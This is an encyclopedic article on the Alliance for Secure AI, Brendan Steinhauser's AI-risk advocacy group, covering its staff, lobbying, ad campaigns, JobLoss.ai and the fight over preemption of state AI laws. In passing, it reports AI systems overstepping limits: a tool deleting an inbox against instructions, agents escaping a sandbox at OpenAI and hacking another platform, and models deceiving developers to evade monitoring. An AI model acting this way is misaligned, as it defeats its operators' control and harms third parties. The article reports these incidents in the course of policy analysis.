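# The Alliance for Secure AI: Brendan Steinhauser's advocacy group on the risks of advanced AI

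## The organisation, its founder and its staff

The Alliance for Secure AI is an American nonprofit that warns the public, journalists and lawmakers about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican campaign strategist from Texas, launched it in June 2025 and runs it as chief executive. The Alliance says in *Our Priorities* that it focuses on organising support for "bipartisan policy solutions", starting with baseline standards for testing advanced models before and after release. It buys advertising, offers its staff for interviews and writes a weekly newsletter, *The Alliance AI Brief*, for policymakers and their aides. In November 2026 it joined three other groups in suing five AI companies to stop them developing or deploying new models, Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

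Two industry bodies have names similar to the Alliance for Secure AI. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes the Open Secure AI Alliance of July 2026, through which the chipmaker and other companies share open security tools. Adkins and Venables (2024) announced the Coalition for Secure AI on Google's behalf in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*.

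The Alliance concentrates on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was frontier AI in 2023 but is not now, so a rule for frontier models would apply to different products from one year to the next. The Alliance and its fellow plaintiffs use "frontier" in much the same way in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which opened the November lawsuit.

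Steinhauser repeatedly warns about loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. He gave a small example in an interview with his home county's newspaper, The Fayette County Record, titled *Steinhauser Discusses AI, Data Centers, National Security, and Humanity’s Future*. Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, had told an AI tool called OpenClaw to ask for confirmation before acting, but it started deleting Yue's inbox anyway. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

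The plaintiffs apply the term more loosely, and to much larger events. Their first example dates from July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a protected environment at OpenAI, got onto the open internet and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI took days to notice. But the plaintiffs describe loss-of-control events as ones in which models "acted without human intervention", which doesn't require that people be unable to stop them, so an agent that an engineer switched off after it misbehaved once would count.

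Preemption, the other term that recurs in the Alliance's work, means that federal law overrides state law. Congress might, for instance, pass an AI law that bars states from enforcing their own. In June 2025, Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, warned that a proposal by US Senator Ted Cruz would leave Texas unable to enforce its new protections against AI-generated child pornography (The Texas Tribune, *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI*, 2025).

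### Legal form and money

The Alliance appears in court under its legal name, Future Tech Insights Inc. It is a 501(c)(3) charity under US tax law, so it pays no federal income tax on its charitable work and its donors can deduct their gifts. It may lobby within limits, for example by paying for an advertisement that urges senators to vote against a bill, but it may not support or oppose candidates for office.

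June 2025 is a better date for the Alliance's launch than July, the month Tina Nguyen gave in The Verge's *Both sides of the aisle hate the AI moratorium* (2025). The Texas Tribune was already quoting Steinhauser as the Alliance's chief executive on 27 June, and The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) covered its first advertisements on 30 June. Nguyen traced the preparatory work to 2024. She called Steinhauser a cofounder but didn't name another founder, while The Hill called him the founder.

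Sources also give different locations for the Alliance. The Texas Tribune called it "Texas-based", presumably because Steinhauser works from Austin. His lobbying filings list a Washington address a few blocks from the Capitol. Granted's *Future Tech Insights Inc*, an entry in an online directory of nonprofits, places the charity in San Francisco and classifies it under community development.

The same entry dates the charity's tax-exempt ruling to 2025 and lists its total assets, annual income and annual revenue as $100,000 each. Those figures are too low to describe the Alliance as a working organisation, since the launch advertising alone cost at least $100,000 and The Alliance for Secure AI's *Staff* page listed ten people in March 2026. The directory's numbers may date from before the launch, or may just be rough.

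A better source would be the Form 990, an annual return that, according to ProPublica, most tax-exempt organisations must file. It shows income, spending and the names of directors. Searches found no Form 990 from Future Tech Insights and no names of its directors, advisers or funders, though such records may well exist. Even a Form 990 might not identify the funders, because charities can usually withhold donors' names from the public copy. Foundations' own lists of grants are often more useful for that. A list of donors would help place the Alliance politically by showing whether its money comes from conservatives, the AI safety field or both. Without one, the best evidence of its politics is the people who work there.

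Registered lobbying goes on under another name. On 20 January 2026 Steinhauser signed The Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026) as chief executive of that separately named body. Its three lobbyists were Steinhauser, Riki Parikh and Caleb Knapp, who all work for the Alliance as well. They lobbied both houses of Congress in 2025 on seven measures, including:

- the annual defence bill
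- the GUARD Act, on children and AI chatbots
- the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, on reporting jobs lost to AI
- the GAIN AI, Chip Security and SAFE Chips Acts, on exports of advanced chips.

Parikh also registered to lobby in Virginia, on 11 December 2025, according to *The Alliance for Secure AI Action*, a VPAP page compiled from state records. American advocacy groups often pair a charity with a 501(c)(4) sister organisation, which can lobby without the charity's limits. The "Action" in the name fits that pattern, but neither filing gives the body's tax status. Either way, the limits on the charity are a poor guide to how much its staff can lobby.

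### Steinhauser's career and views

Steinhauser comes from Flatonia, a small town in Fayette County, Texas, and has advised Republicans on and off for about 20 years. From 2009 to 2012 he was national director of federal and state campaigns at FreedomWorks, a group that organised activists for lower taxes and smaller government. He travelled to more than 40 states for the job while those activists were forming the Tea Party movement. He was also the lead organiser of the Taxpayer March on Washington of 12 September 2009, which the Alliance describes on its staff page as the largest protest by limited-government activists in US history.

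In 2012 he and his wife, Randan, opened a consulting firm, Steinhauser Strategies. He ran Senator John Cornyn's re-election campaign in 2014 and managed campaigns for two Texas congressmen, Michael McCaul and Dan Crenshaw. All three candidates won. He taught politics as an adjunct professor at St. Edward's University in Austin and served as an officer in the Texas State Guard, which he joined in 2020. His only listed tie to an older AI policy group is a seat on the board of the AI Policy Institute, a think tank known for its AI polling. His biography gives no date for the appointment, so it is unclear whether the seat led him to found the Alliance or came afterwards.

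Steinhauser's Tea Party years help to explain how the Alliance works. He told The Verge that Republicans in Congress would go along with the AI industry's money and influence until more ordinary people called them, turned up at town hall meetings and spoke out on social media. Tea Party activists put that kind of pressure on members of Congress over health care in 2009.

They wanted less government then, but Steinhauser now wants rules for an industry. Asked about Cruz, he said he shared the senator's dislike of burdensome regulation. He made an exception for advanced AI, which he called "a different category", saying that people could easily lose control of it and that the companies were not taking the necessary precautions.

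He made a similar exception in economics when he spoke to The Fayette County Record, apparently in the spring of 2026. For 200 years, he said, new industries had replaced declining ones and people had grown richer, but he expected this time to be different, with AI able to replace 70 to 90 percent of all jobs. His evidence was thin. He pointed to software engineers, of whom "maybe one out of ten" would still have a job a year later, and to similar worries among lawyers and paralegals. He did not explain why new kinds of work would not appear, which is the first thing an economist who believes in the older pattern would ask.

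Steinhauser's current reasons for worrying about AI are clearer than how he came to worry about it. When Nguyen asked what had changed for the average voter, he credited journalists, naming Kevin Roose, Ezra Klein and Ross Douthat, and what he called the DeepSeek moment, when a Chinese company's cheap and capable model caught the public's attention early in 2025. Nguyen dates the start of Steinhauser's work on the Alliance to 2024, so DeepSeek cannot have prompted it. Steinhauser does not describe in either interview a book, meeting or other experience that changed his own view.

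Steinhauser comes closest to giving a personal reason in the Fayette County interview. He said that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had called AI a competitor species, and admitted that this sounded "a little sci fi". His own argument was that if people create something they can't control, everyone is "in the same boat", and he said he had no better argument to offer.

Steinhauser wants companies to show that they can control their systems before they build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The Alliance's position was milder at first. Around the time of the launch, *Shifting the Narrative*, a promotional article in International Business Times, described a group that wanted more work on keeping AI systems controllable and understandable but was not asking for a halt.

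In May 2026 Steinhauser signed a letter in which more than 60 allies of President Trump urged the president to test and approve the most powerful AI models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which reported on the letter, called him a conservative anti-AI activist. His career fits the word "conservative", but "anti-AI" fits less well because he told the Fayette County paper that narrow uses of AI were "really good" and could help to cure diseases.

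### The staff

Steinhauser's nine colleagues come from both parties. The list below is based on the staff page as of March 2026, and people may have joined or left since.

| Name | Post | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Riki Parikh | Policy director | Senior counselor at the Department of Homeland Security; aide to Democratic senators Michael Bennet and Mark Warner; Meta and LinkedIn |
| Caleb Knapp | Senior policy manager | Harris for President; office of Democratic congresswoman Joyce Beatty; FGS Global, a consultancy |
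| Peyton Hornberger | Communications director | Young Americans for Liberty, a libertarian youth organisation |
| Stephanie Justice | Press secretary | Democratic National Committee; Nevada Democratic Party |
| Lilly Rozansky | Press assistant | Campaign of Democratic congressman Mark Pocan; office of Democratic congressman Kevin Mullin |
| Anang Mittal | Managing director, creative | Head of digital for the Speaker of the House; creative director for Senator Mitch McConnell; YouTube |
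| Dylan Oliver | Social media manager | Young Americans for Liberty |
| Cameron Glass | Creative assistant | Center for Strategic and International Studies; Middle East Institute |
| Josiah Gaiter | Operations director | Nonprofit management; adviser to local, state and federal campaigns |

Counting Steinhauser, four of the ten come from Republican or libertarian politics and four from Democratic politics. The biographies of Gaiter and Glass mention no party. Nguyen claimed to be shocked that one political organisation in 2025 could employ people from both the Biden administration and Speaker Mike Johnson's office.

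The leadership is less evenly balanced. Three of the five people at the top (the chief executive and the heads of policy, communications, creative work and operations) come from the right, and one, Parikh, comes from the Democratic side. The work also divides roughly along party lines. Mittal and Oliver, who run the videos and social media accounts, learned that work on the right, and Oliver's biography mentions that Elon Musk and the Republican senators Rand Paul and Josh Hawley have shared his work. Two Democrats handle policy and are also two of the group's three federal lobbyists. "Conservative-facing" therefore fairly describes the founder and much of the group's public messaging, but not the people who work on legislation.

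The Alliance also claims "deep expertise in technology" on its staff page. Two of the staff used to work at companies that the Alliance is now suing. Parikh worked on public affairs at Meta, and Mittal was on the YouTube team that dealt with elections. Parikh also advised on emerging technology at Homeland Security. But none of the ten biographies mentions building AI systems or doing technical research on them. For its claims about what AI models can do, the Alliance has to rely on outside researchers, journalists and the companies' own statements.

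## The 2025 advertising campaign and the message to conservatives

The Alliance began running its first advertisements, one video for conservatives and one for liberals, in the Washington area on 30 June 2025. The Hill put the cost of the campaign at six figures. The Senate was then debating a budget bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI, and the senators and aides working on it were among the likely viewers.

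The conservative version ran on Fox News and Newsmax. It used a clip from Senator Ted Cruz's podcast in which Cruz asks Elon Musk about the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity" and Musk says they are likely 20 percent. Steve Bannon, a former aide to President Trump, then warns that "productivity" gains for tech companies mean eliminating the people who now do tech work.

The Alliance aimed the liberal version at viewers of MSNBC and CNN. In it, Ezra Klein, a New York Times podcaster, calls AI the most disruptive thing ever to hit labour markets. Senator Bernie Sanders says that the job a viewer has today won't exist in 10 or 15 years.

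Cruz was a pointed choice because he was leading the Senate effort to restrain state AI laws. Three days before the launch, The Texas Tribune reported that the Alliance planned to highlight past alarm from conservatives, including Cruz, about superhuman AI "going rogue". But in the exchange that The Hill quoted, Cruz only asks a question, and the alarming figure of 20 percent comes from Musk. He gives no calculation for it there, so it is best treated as his guess.

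The two versions have different casts, but Bannon and Sanders make almost the same point about jobs. The versions differ most on extinction. The Hill quoted a line about it from the conservative spot, while both of its quotations from the liberal spot are about work.

### The arguments used with conservatives

Steinhauser made a much longer case to conservatives in *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI* (2025), published on the conservative opinion site Townhall nine days before the advertisements appeared. He named Republicans and media figures who had already spoken up about AI, including Josh Hawley, Ron DeSantis, Bannon and Tucker Carlson, and argued that conservatives had a duty to act while they held power.

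He devoted the most space to distrust of large companies. He wrote that technology companies would invest at least $300 billion in AI in 2025, and asked whether conservatives could let firms with "left-wing leanings" concentrate still more power and wealth in San Francisco. He accused the industry of censoring social media and search results and of colluding with the Biden administration, and concluded that Google, Meta and OpenAI should not get a "blank check". He later expressed the same distrust of the people around Trump, saying in an interview carried by the Daily Herald that a "small cabal of tech bros" was pressing the president to act against his own base's wishes.

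Steinhauser next warned in the Townhall article that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, might help big companies and the government track citizens and silence dissent. He compared the danger to the National Security Agency spying scandal of 2013. Peyton Hornberger, the Alliance's communications director, criticised the data company Palantir's use of AI in USA Today on 25 July 2025, under a headline about AI that "could surveil US citizens". The argument needs little adjustment for USA Today's general readership, because fear of government spying is also common on the left.

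Steinhauser cited predictions that AI would "break" the career ladder for young Americans. In the same article, he welcomed AI investment as a possible source of new jobs and growth, which he called hallmarks of the conservative cause. He did not say which effect would be larger.

In the Townhall article, Steinhauser described China as an enemy that might misuse AI. He recalled Ronald Reagan's struggle with Soviet communism and warned that hostile states or terrorists could use AI to design a biological weapon, seize power and water systems, or launch crippling cyberattacks. Opponents of regulation also cite China. Doug Kelly, head of the industry-aligned American Edge Project, told The Texas Tribune that the United States was in a race with China and that a patchwork of state rules would slow it down. Steinhauser did not answer that objection in the article. The export bills that the Alliance's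 sister organisation lobbied on come closer to answering it, since limits on chip sales could hold China back without loosening any rules at home.

By September 2026 Steinhauser was calling for an agreement between the United States and China on governing AI. This can be consistent with treating China as a rival, since Reagan signed an arms treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987, but it is harder for a conservative reader to accept than the position in the Townhall article.

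The Townhall article did not mention children. The Alliance had taken up the subject by September 2025, when it criticised Meta and OpenAI for what it called failures to prevent harm to children. It addressed this criticism to the general public, though the subject clearly appeals to conservatives who worry about the family.

Steinhauser came closer to a religious or moral argument in *Will Investing In AI Cost Us Our Humanity?*, published in the Daily Wire, another conservative outlet. He discussed a Trump order to give the armed forces advanced AI while ensuring its "responsible use", and complained that the industry's allies in government often ignored those two words. As with the Cruz clip, he was holding a Republican to something already on record.

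### How much room loss of control gets

The Townhall article hardly mentions loss of control. Steinhauser called AI a "very real threat to humanity" near the beginning, but his examples were lost careers and foreign enemies. People cause the harm in nearly every danger he went on to describe, with executives censoring, officials spying and terrorists building weapons. He never described an AI system that disobeys the people running it. A reader could therefore accept the whole article and still think AI is safe in the right hands, which is the belief that warnings about loss of control are meant to challenge.

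Steinhauser was more direct with general audiences. In a promotional article that International Business Times ran around the launch, he said that people building something more intelligent than themselves had better be sure they can keep it aligned with human values, and "right now, we don't know that we can." He made a similar case in The Village Voice's *What Happens When AI Starts to Think for Itself*, which also reads as publicity, saying that experts were warning that AGI and superintelligence could arrive within a decade or two.

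The Alliance often put more immediate harms first outside the conservative press too. The petition for its 2025 open letter, *Demand Transparency and Accountability in AI Now*, begins with the economy, the job market and national security. Those subjects are easier to explain than a machine that resists correction, and in 2025 there were fewer real incidents of such resistance to cite.

By 2026, conservative readers could find plain references to the risk of losing control of AI. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, a Washington Examiner opinion article urging Trump to seek an AI treaty with Xi Jinping, refers in its first paragraph to "human beings losing control of AI". Steinhauser's own interview with The Fayette County Record that year, which included a story about an AI tool deleting an inbox, also focused much more on control than his Townhall article had.

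### Television, newspapers and the newsletter

NBC 5 in Dallas–Fort Worth covered the Alliance's formation in 2025 on a politics programme, under a headline that began "Straight out of science fiction". Policy director Riki Parikh appeared on FOX 5 in Washington in July 2026. Steinhauser told The Texas Tribune that Texas's AI act was a positive and necessary way to "pump the brakes".

National reporters had a different interest in Steinhauser, as a Republican who disagreed with a Republican president. In September 2025, Politico published a long article on Trump's supporters and AI. Raw Story's *'MAGA is getting worried'* relayed its main finding, that Trump's AI plan had set off a backlash among some of the biggest figures in the America First movement. Politico described the Alliance as a bipartisan nonprofit pursuing a "middle-ground approach". In December 2025, TIME mentioned Steinhauser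 in the article that named the "architects of AI" its Person of the Year. Such coverage makes the Alliance better known, but it also depends on a split among Republicans that the Alliance did not create, since Hawley, Bannon and others were already arguing with the White House.

The *Alliance AI Brief*, the Alliance for Secure AI's weekly newsletter on developments in policy and legislation, is meant for policymakers, a far smaller group. It could matter with only a few hundred readers if they were the right ones, but searches found no circulation figures.

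### JobLoss.ai

In March 2026 the Alliance launched JobLoss.ai, a website that counts layoffs linked to AI. Michalewski (2026), in *Four tools that measure AI's impact on the job market*, explained its method. The Alliance collects reports of mass layoffs since 1 January 2025 from AP, Reuters, CNBC and other large outlets, then puts each one into a category:

- **Explicit:** the company blamed AI or automation in an official statement.
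- **Blamed:** credible media identified AI as the main cause.
- **Mixed:** AI came up alongside other reasons for restructuring.

The mixed category could inflate the total. If a company cuts 1,000 jobs after a merger, a fall in sales and some automation, the count may include all 1,000, because Michalewski mentions no discount for such cases.

The published totals are hard to reconcile. Michalewski saw more than 68,000 jobs on the counter, for the United States alone, apparently in March 2026. An online encyclopedia entry, *Alliance for Secure AI*, gave more than 127,000 for April, but the figure reported for June is more than 125,000. A running total of past layoffs should not fall unless somebody removes or corrects entries. The jump from March to April might come from adding layoffs abroad, or from a few very large announcements. The June figure is weaker than the April one because the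 press article cited for it dates from March. The evidence supports little more than "roughly 125,000 by mid-2026," and searches found no later total.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, keeps a similar count of announced job cuts. It linked 55,000 US cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025 (Fortune, 2026) and more than 87,000 in 2026 by early June (Moadel, 2026, *AI Layoffs Already Have Surpassed Last Year's Total*). The total of about 142,000 is roughly in line with the Alliance's number, but this is weak evidence about what caused the cuts, since both counts rely heavily on what companies say.

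Companies have reasons to attribute layoffs to AI whether or not it replaced anyone. Investors, for example, may respond better to news of efficiency than to an admission of a mistake. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm quoted by Fortune, suspected that some companies were presenting layoffs as good news when the real reason was something like earlier overhiring. Critics call this "AI washing".

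A company may also cut jobs because of AI without having AI do the work. Lee's separate *AI Layoffs Tracker* includes layoffs made to fund AI investment. If a firm dismisses 500 people to pay for data centres, AI has not taken over their tasks, so a policy of retraining workers whose tasks AI can do would not address the cause of those layoffs.

The count can also be too low, because JobLoss.ai would probably miss a firm that stops hiring graduates but lays no one off. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford policy brief, concluded that AI's effect on overall employment was likely small but that it might be partly why new graduates were struggling.

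California has tried tracking job losses through unemployment insurance claims, a method that doesn't rely on employers' explanations (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026, *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*). In June 2026, Padilla (2026), in *California launches tool to track whether AI is costing workers jobs*, reported that the first results showed no statewide rise in claims from workers in occupations highly exposed to AI. The method can miss people looking for a first job, because they generally can't claim unemployment insurance. In August, Lorica (2026), in *AI and the Job Market*, still found no mass technological unemployment in broad measures, and judged that AI was changing work faster than it was changing employment.

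For scale, 125,000 jobs is less than 0.1 percent of the roughly 145 million American workers in the occupational data that Michalewski cites. Steinhauser's forecast that AI could replace most jobs concerns the future, so a small count today doesn't refute it, but JobLoss.ai gives it very little support. The site is more useful as a list of announcements that reporters can check individually than as a measure of AI's effect on employment.

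### Whether the different messages are opportunistic

The Alliance showed one advertisement to Fox viewers and another to MSNBC viewers. This need not be deceptive, though it invites the complaint that the Alliance tells each side whatever will work on it, because there can be several honest reasons for one policy. A parent and an insurer, for example, may support a law on smoke alarms for different reasons.

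Much of the campaign fits that reply. The Alliance was open about running two versions, and Steinhauser said his group talked to "left, right, center, everyone". It publishes a single set of priorities for all of them, including safety tests and "meaningful human control over consequential decisions". Caution about technology is also a sincere conservative position. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) argued that wanting to protect society from harmful innovations is an especially conservative impulse.

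The AI industry's political spending has been less open than the Alliance's campaign, whose viewers knew that the subject was AI. Before the March 2026 primary in Texas, a group tied to the super PAC network Leading the Future promoted the Republican candidate Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that the advertisement never explicitly mentioned AI, although the network's backers included OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman.

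The reply is weaker for some of the arguments in Townhall. A fair test is whether Steinhauser would repeat a claim to the other audience. He could easily repeat Bannon's warning about tech workers, since Sanders says much the same. He probably would not repeat the charge that technology companies colluded with the Biden administration, especially as the Alliance employs people who worked in that administration. That charge also does little to support the policy, because even if every accusation of censorship were true, it would not follow that a model needs testing for dangerous abilities.

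Jobs raise a similar problem on both sides. A model could pass every safety test and still replace paralegals. Fear of unemployment supports measures such as making companies report the jobs they cut because of AI, the subject of one bill on the sister organisation's lobbying list, but it doesn't obviously support testing models before release. Someone who joined the cause over jobs might be surprised to find the Alliance asking a court in November 2026 to stop new models altogether because of catastrophic risk.

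Conservatives may also ask who is behind a message. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) raised that question about two other nonprofits, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, citing their staffing and financial ties. Steinhauser's career gives the Alliance some protection from the same suspicion, and a public list of donors would give it more.

### Reach, persuasion and Republican opinion

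The Alliance appears to have published no measure of how well any of this worked. Searches found no audience figures for the 2025 advertisements, no survey of people who saw them and no experiment. A fairly simple experiment would show the spot to some Republicans chosen at random and an unrelated video to others, then compare their answers on AI policy. Without such an experiment, views or press mentions would show only that people had come across the message.

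The campaign was small compared with what other groups spent a year later. The Future of Life Institute, an older AI safety organisation, planned to spend up to $8 million on a campaign that began in five states, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). Public First Action announced $15 million to support Republicans who had backed AI safeguards, including more than $7 million for advertising, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. A six-figure ad purchase can have more effect if it concentrates on Washington, but it is unlikely to have changed national opinion.

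Polls suggest that the public was receptive anyway. In a 2025 Gallup survey cited by KEYT, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. KEYT did not break the result down by party, but if about 45 percent of adults are Republican or lean Republican, at least 25 of those 80 points must come from them, even if everyone else agreed. That is about 56 percent of this group, and the true share is probably higher.

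Searches found no recent poll of Republicans alone, and the other evidence is mostly about activists and politicians. The Institute for Family Studies' *Could MAGA Turn Trump Against AI?* (2026) described an AI safety movement growing among Trump's supporters, and Bannon signed the same letter to Trump as Steinhauser that May. Axios called the signatories a "vocal faction" of the base. Steinhauser went further than this evidence when he said in the Daily Herald interview that "MAGA is not for this," though the Gallup result suggests he is right about the general direction.

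The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac polling cited in TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*. The Alliance launched and advertised between those polls. In the same period, many AI products launched and companies announced tens of thousands of layoffs that they linked to AI. These are likelier causes of the increase than the Alliance's two advertisements, which were aimed at Washington.

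## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

The Alliance launched while Congress was deciding whether states could keep regulating AI. House Republicans had used the 2025 budget bill to propose a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions with little bearing on the budget from such bills. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the provision so that states would have to comply with the moratorium if they wanted funds from a federal broadband programme.

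Supporters kept softening the proposal, renaming it a "temporary pause", exempting general laws that aren't specific to AI, and shortening it from ten years to five, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The Alliance opposed the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

Senators agreed less than that margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the measure, also voted to remove it, but only after his compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee collapsed. *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (Kim and O'Brien, 2026) describes Blackburn as "instrumental" in defeating the measure.

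### How each approach would treat the same state law

The state laws at stake mostly require transparency from AI developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared bills in California, New York and Michigan and found that all three would require major developers to publish their safety and security plans. California's became law as SB 53 and New York's as the RAISE Act.

Suppose a state with a law of this kind also requires developers to report serious incidents within three days. On 1 March a developer discovers that someone has stolen its newest model.

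- Under a moratorium, the law stays on the books but the state can't enforce it. If Congress has passed no rule of its own, the developer doesn't have to report the theft to anyone. The state can enforce its law again when the moratorium ends.
- Under full preemption, Congress sets one rule, say a report within 15 days, and states may not add to it. The developer has until 16 March.
- Under a federal floor, a national minimum standard that states may exceed, the 15-day rule applies everywhere, but this state's stricter rule survives. The developer must report to the state by 4 March.

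The effect of preemption depends on what Congress enacts in place of the state laws. Full preemption with a federal rule that required nothing would work like a permanent moratorium. The 2025 proposal would have done close to that for five or ten years, which made it easy to oppose. Later proposals offered more in exchange, and the Alliance's responses became more complicated.

### Cruz's sandbox and Trump's order

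In September 2025 Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would have let AI companies ask the White House science office to waive or change federal regulations that impeded them. Waivers would last two years, and companies could renew them for a total of up to ten years. The bill dealt with federal rules and did not preempt state laws, but combined with a moratorium on state AI laws, it could have left some AI products with very little oversight from either level of government.

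In *Who gets to play in the AI sandbox?*, an article for the conservative site American Thinker, Steinhauser (2025) called the proposal "far too short-sighted" to deal with the problems superintelligence could cause. He urged Congress to listen to constituents instead of "Big Tech" and said America could remain the dominant developer of AI while keeping people safe. There is no sign that Congress passed the bill.

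Congressional leaders next tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill in November. That failed too, as Jones (2026) noted in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute. The Alliance's sister organisation, The Alliance for Secure AI Action, had registered in late October and lobbied on the bill, but it did not report its position or which part of the bill it lobbied on. It may have been opposing preemption or supporting limits on chip exports, which senators had tried to attach to the same bill.

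President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order could not repeal any state law, so it relied on pressure from federal agencies. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones and declare states that had them ineligible for certain broadband money. The Alliance opposed the order.

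Six months later, much of it had not been carried out. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) found in June that Commerce had published neither its list nor its funding notice. The Federal Communications Commission was due to consider a national disclosure standard within 90 days of the list, so that step was delayed too. The Federal Trade Commission had not issued its policy statement either. No evidence connects these delays to the Alliance or any other opponent.

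### The White House framework and the House draft

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework. Under it, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and local decisions about where to build data centres. They would lose the power to regulate how companies develop AI, and they could not penalise a developer when somebody else broke the law with its product. House Republican leaders quickly endorsed the framework.

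Steinhauser told Kim and O'Brien that some companies openly hoped to replace human labour, and that "tinkering at the edges" with worker training would make no difference. He also reportedly said that the framework offered "no path to accountability". That is a little overstated, since a state could still sue a developer for fraud. But the framework would have given much more protection to a developer whose model helped someone else commit a crime. It did not address out-of-control AI agents.

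On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much more detailed draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act, which Mollenkamp described in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Licensed private auditors would check on them twice a year, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years.

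Steinhauser praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, and he defended its audits in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). But he opposed its preemption of state laws, and the Alliance called for a federal floor that would let states adopt stronger protections.

His wording in Mollenkamp's article was less strict. He said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". A strong enough federal law could meet that test and still stop states from going further, while a federal floor would let them. In negotiations, a bill's sponsor could therefore offer the Alliance tougher federal rules in return for giving up the state ones.

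Steinhauser also said that existing state laws did far more for child safety and consumer protection than the draft would. But the draft would not have preempted state laws on the use of AI. DLA Piper's *US Federal* concluded that many such laws, including ones on companion chatbots, would be unaffected. Steinhauser's point holds only if courts read "development" broadly, as some opponents feared they would.

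Incident reporting would have given him a better example. The state laws count it as a critical safety incident when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. Such deception is close to what the Alliance means by loss of control. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition left this out, but was broader in another way because it could cover incidents before anyone was harmed.

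Accounts differed on whether the state frontier laws would survive. Trahan's office, the better guide here because Trahan sponsored the bill, said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. DLA Piper thought the wording could preempt all three, but the Washington Examiner said that the draft would not override Illinois's new law on the largest models.

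### From the FRONTIER Act to December 2026

The sponsors introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, announced in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would override new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, but mostly leave regulation of AI's deployment and use to the states. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group that wants AI safeguards, objected that states would lose their powers immediately, while the private audit market meant to replace them would take years to set up. The new preemption also had no end date, whereas the June draft's would have expired after three years.

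The Alliance's response was gentler. In the Fortune article *Congress needs an AI framework now*, the group's senior policy manager, Knapp (2026), asked lawmakers not to let preemption "derail" a federal law. He cited the FRONTIER Act as evidence that Congress could debate AI seriously, but he did not endorse it or mention that it contained preemption. He wrote that a bill should not have to settle every question about federal and state authority.

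Sponsors could read that as a request to drop preemption, or as a hint that the Alliance might accept some of it. Knapp's examples of subjects for states to handle were child safety and data centre construction, which the FRONTIER Act largely left to them anyway. The first reading is more likely, since he spent much of the article attacking the arguments for preemption, but he never said which provisions the Alliance would reject.

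By December, Congress had three major proposals before it. The newsletter Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that none had become law and none would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways.

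Searches found no statement by the Alliance on any of them. Its earlier positions suggest it would favor the approval requirement in the MONITOR Act and the liability provisions in the SAFE AI Act, and want firmer standards in the FRONTIER Act. All three now look more like the floor it asked for in June, at least on preemption.

### The case for one national rule

A company trains a model once and then sells it across the country. If California dictates how to train or test the model, customers in Ohio get a product built to rules that nobody in Ohio voted for. Frazier made the constitutional argument in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee. He argued that matters affecting the whole nation's economic and political stability belong to the federal government, and that Congress's failure to act does not give states the power to handle them.

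The more familiar argument for preemption is cost. The Insurance Journal (2025) reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, told Bloomberg that fifty states were "running in fifty different directions" and that complying would be especially hard for startups. For example, if each differing law required $100,000 of legal work, ten of them would cost a company $1 million. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a firm with eight employees might have to close.

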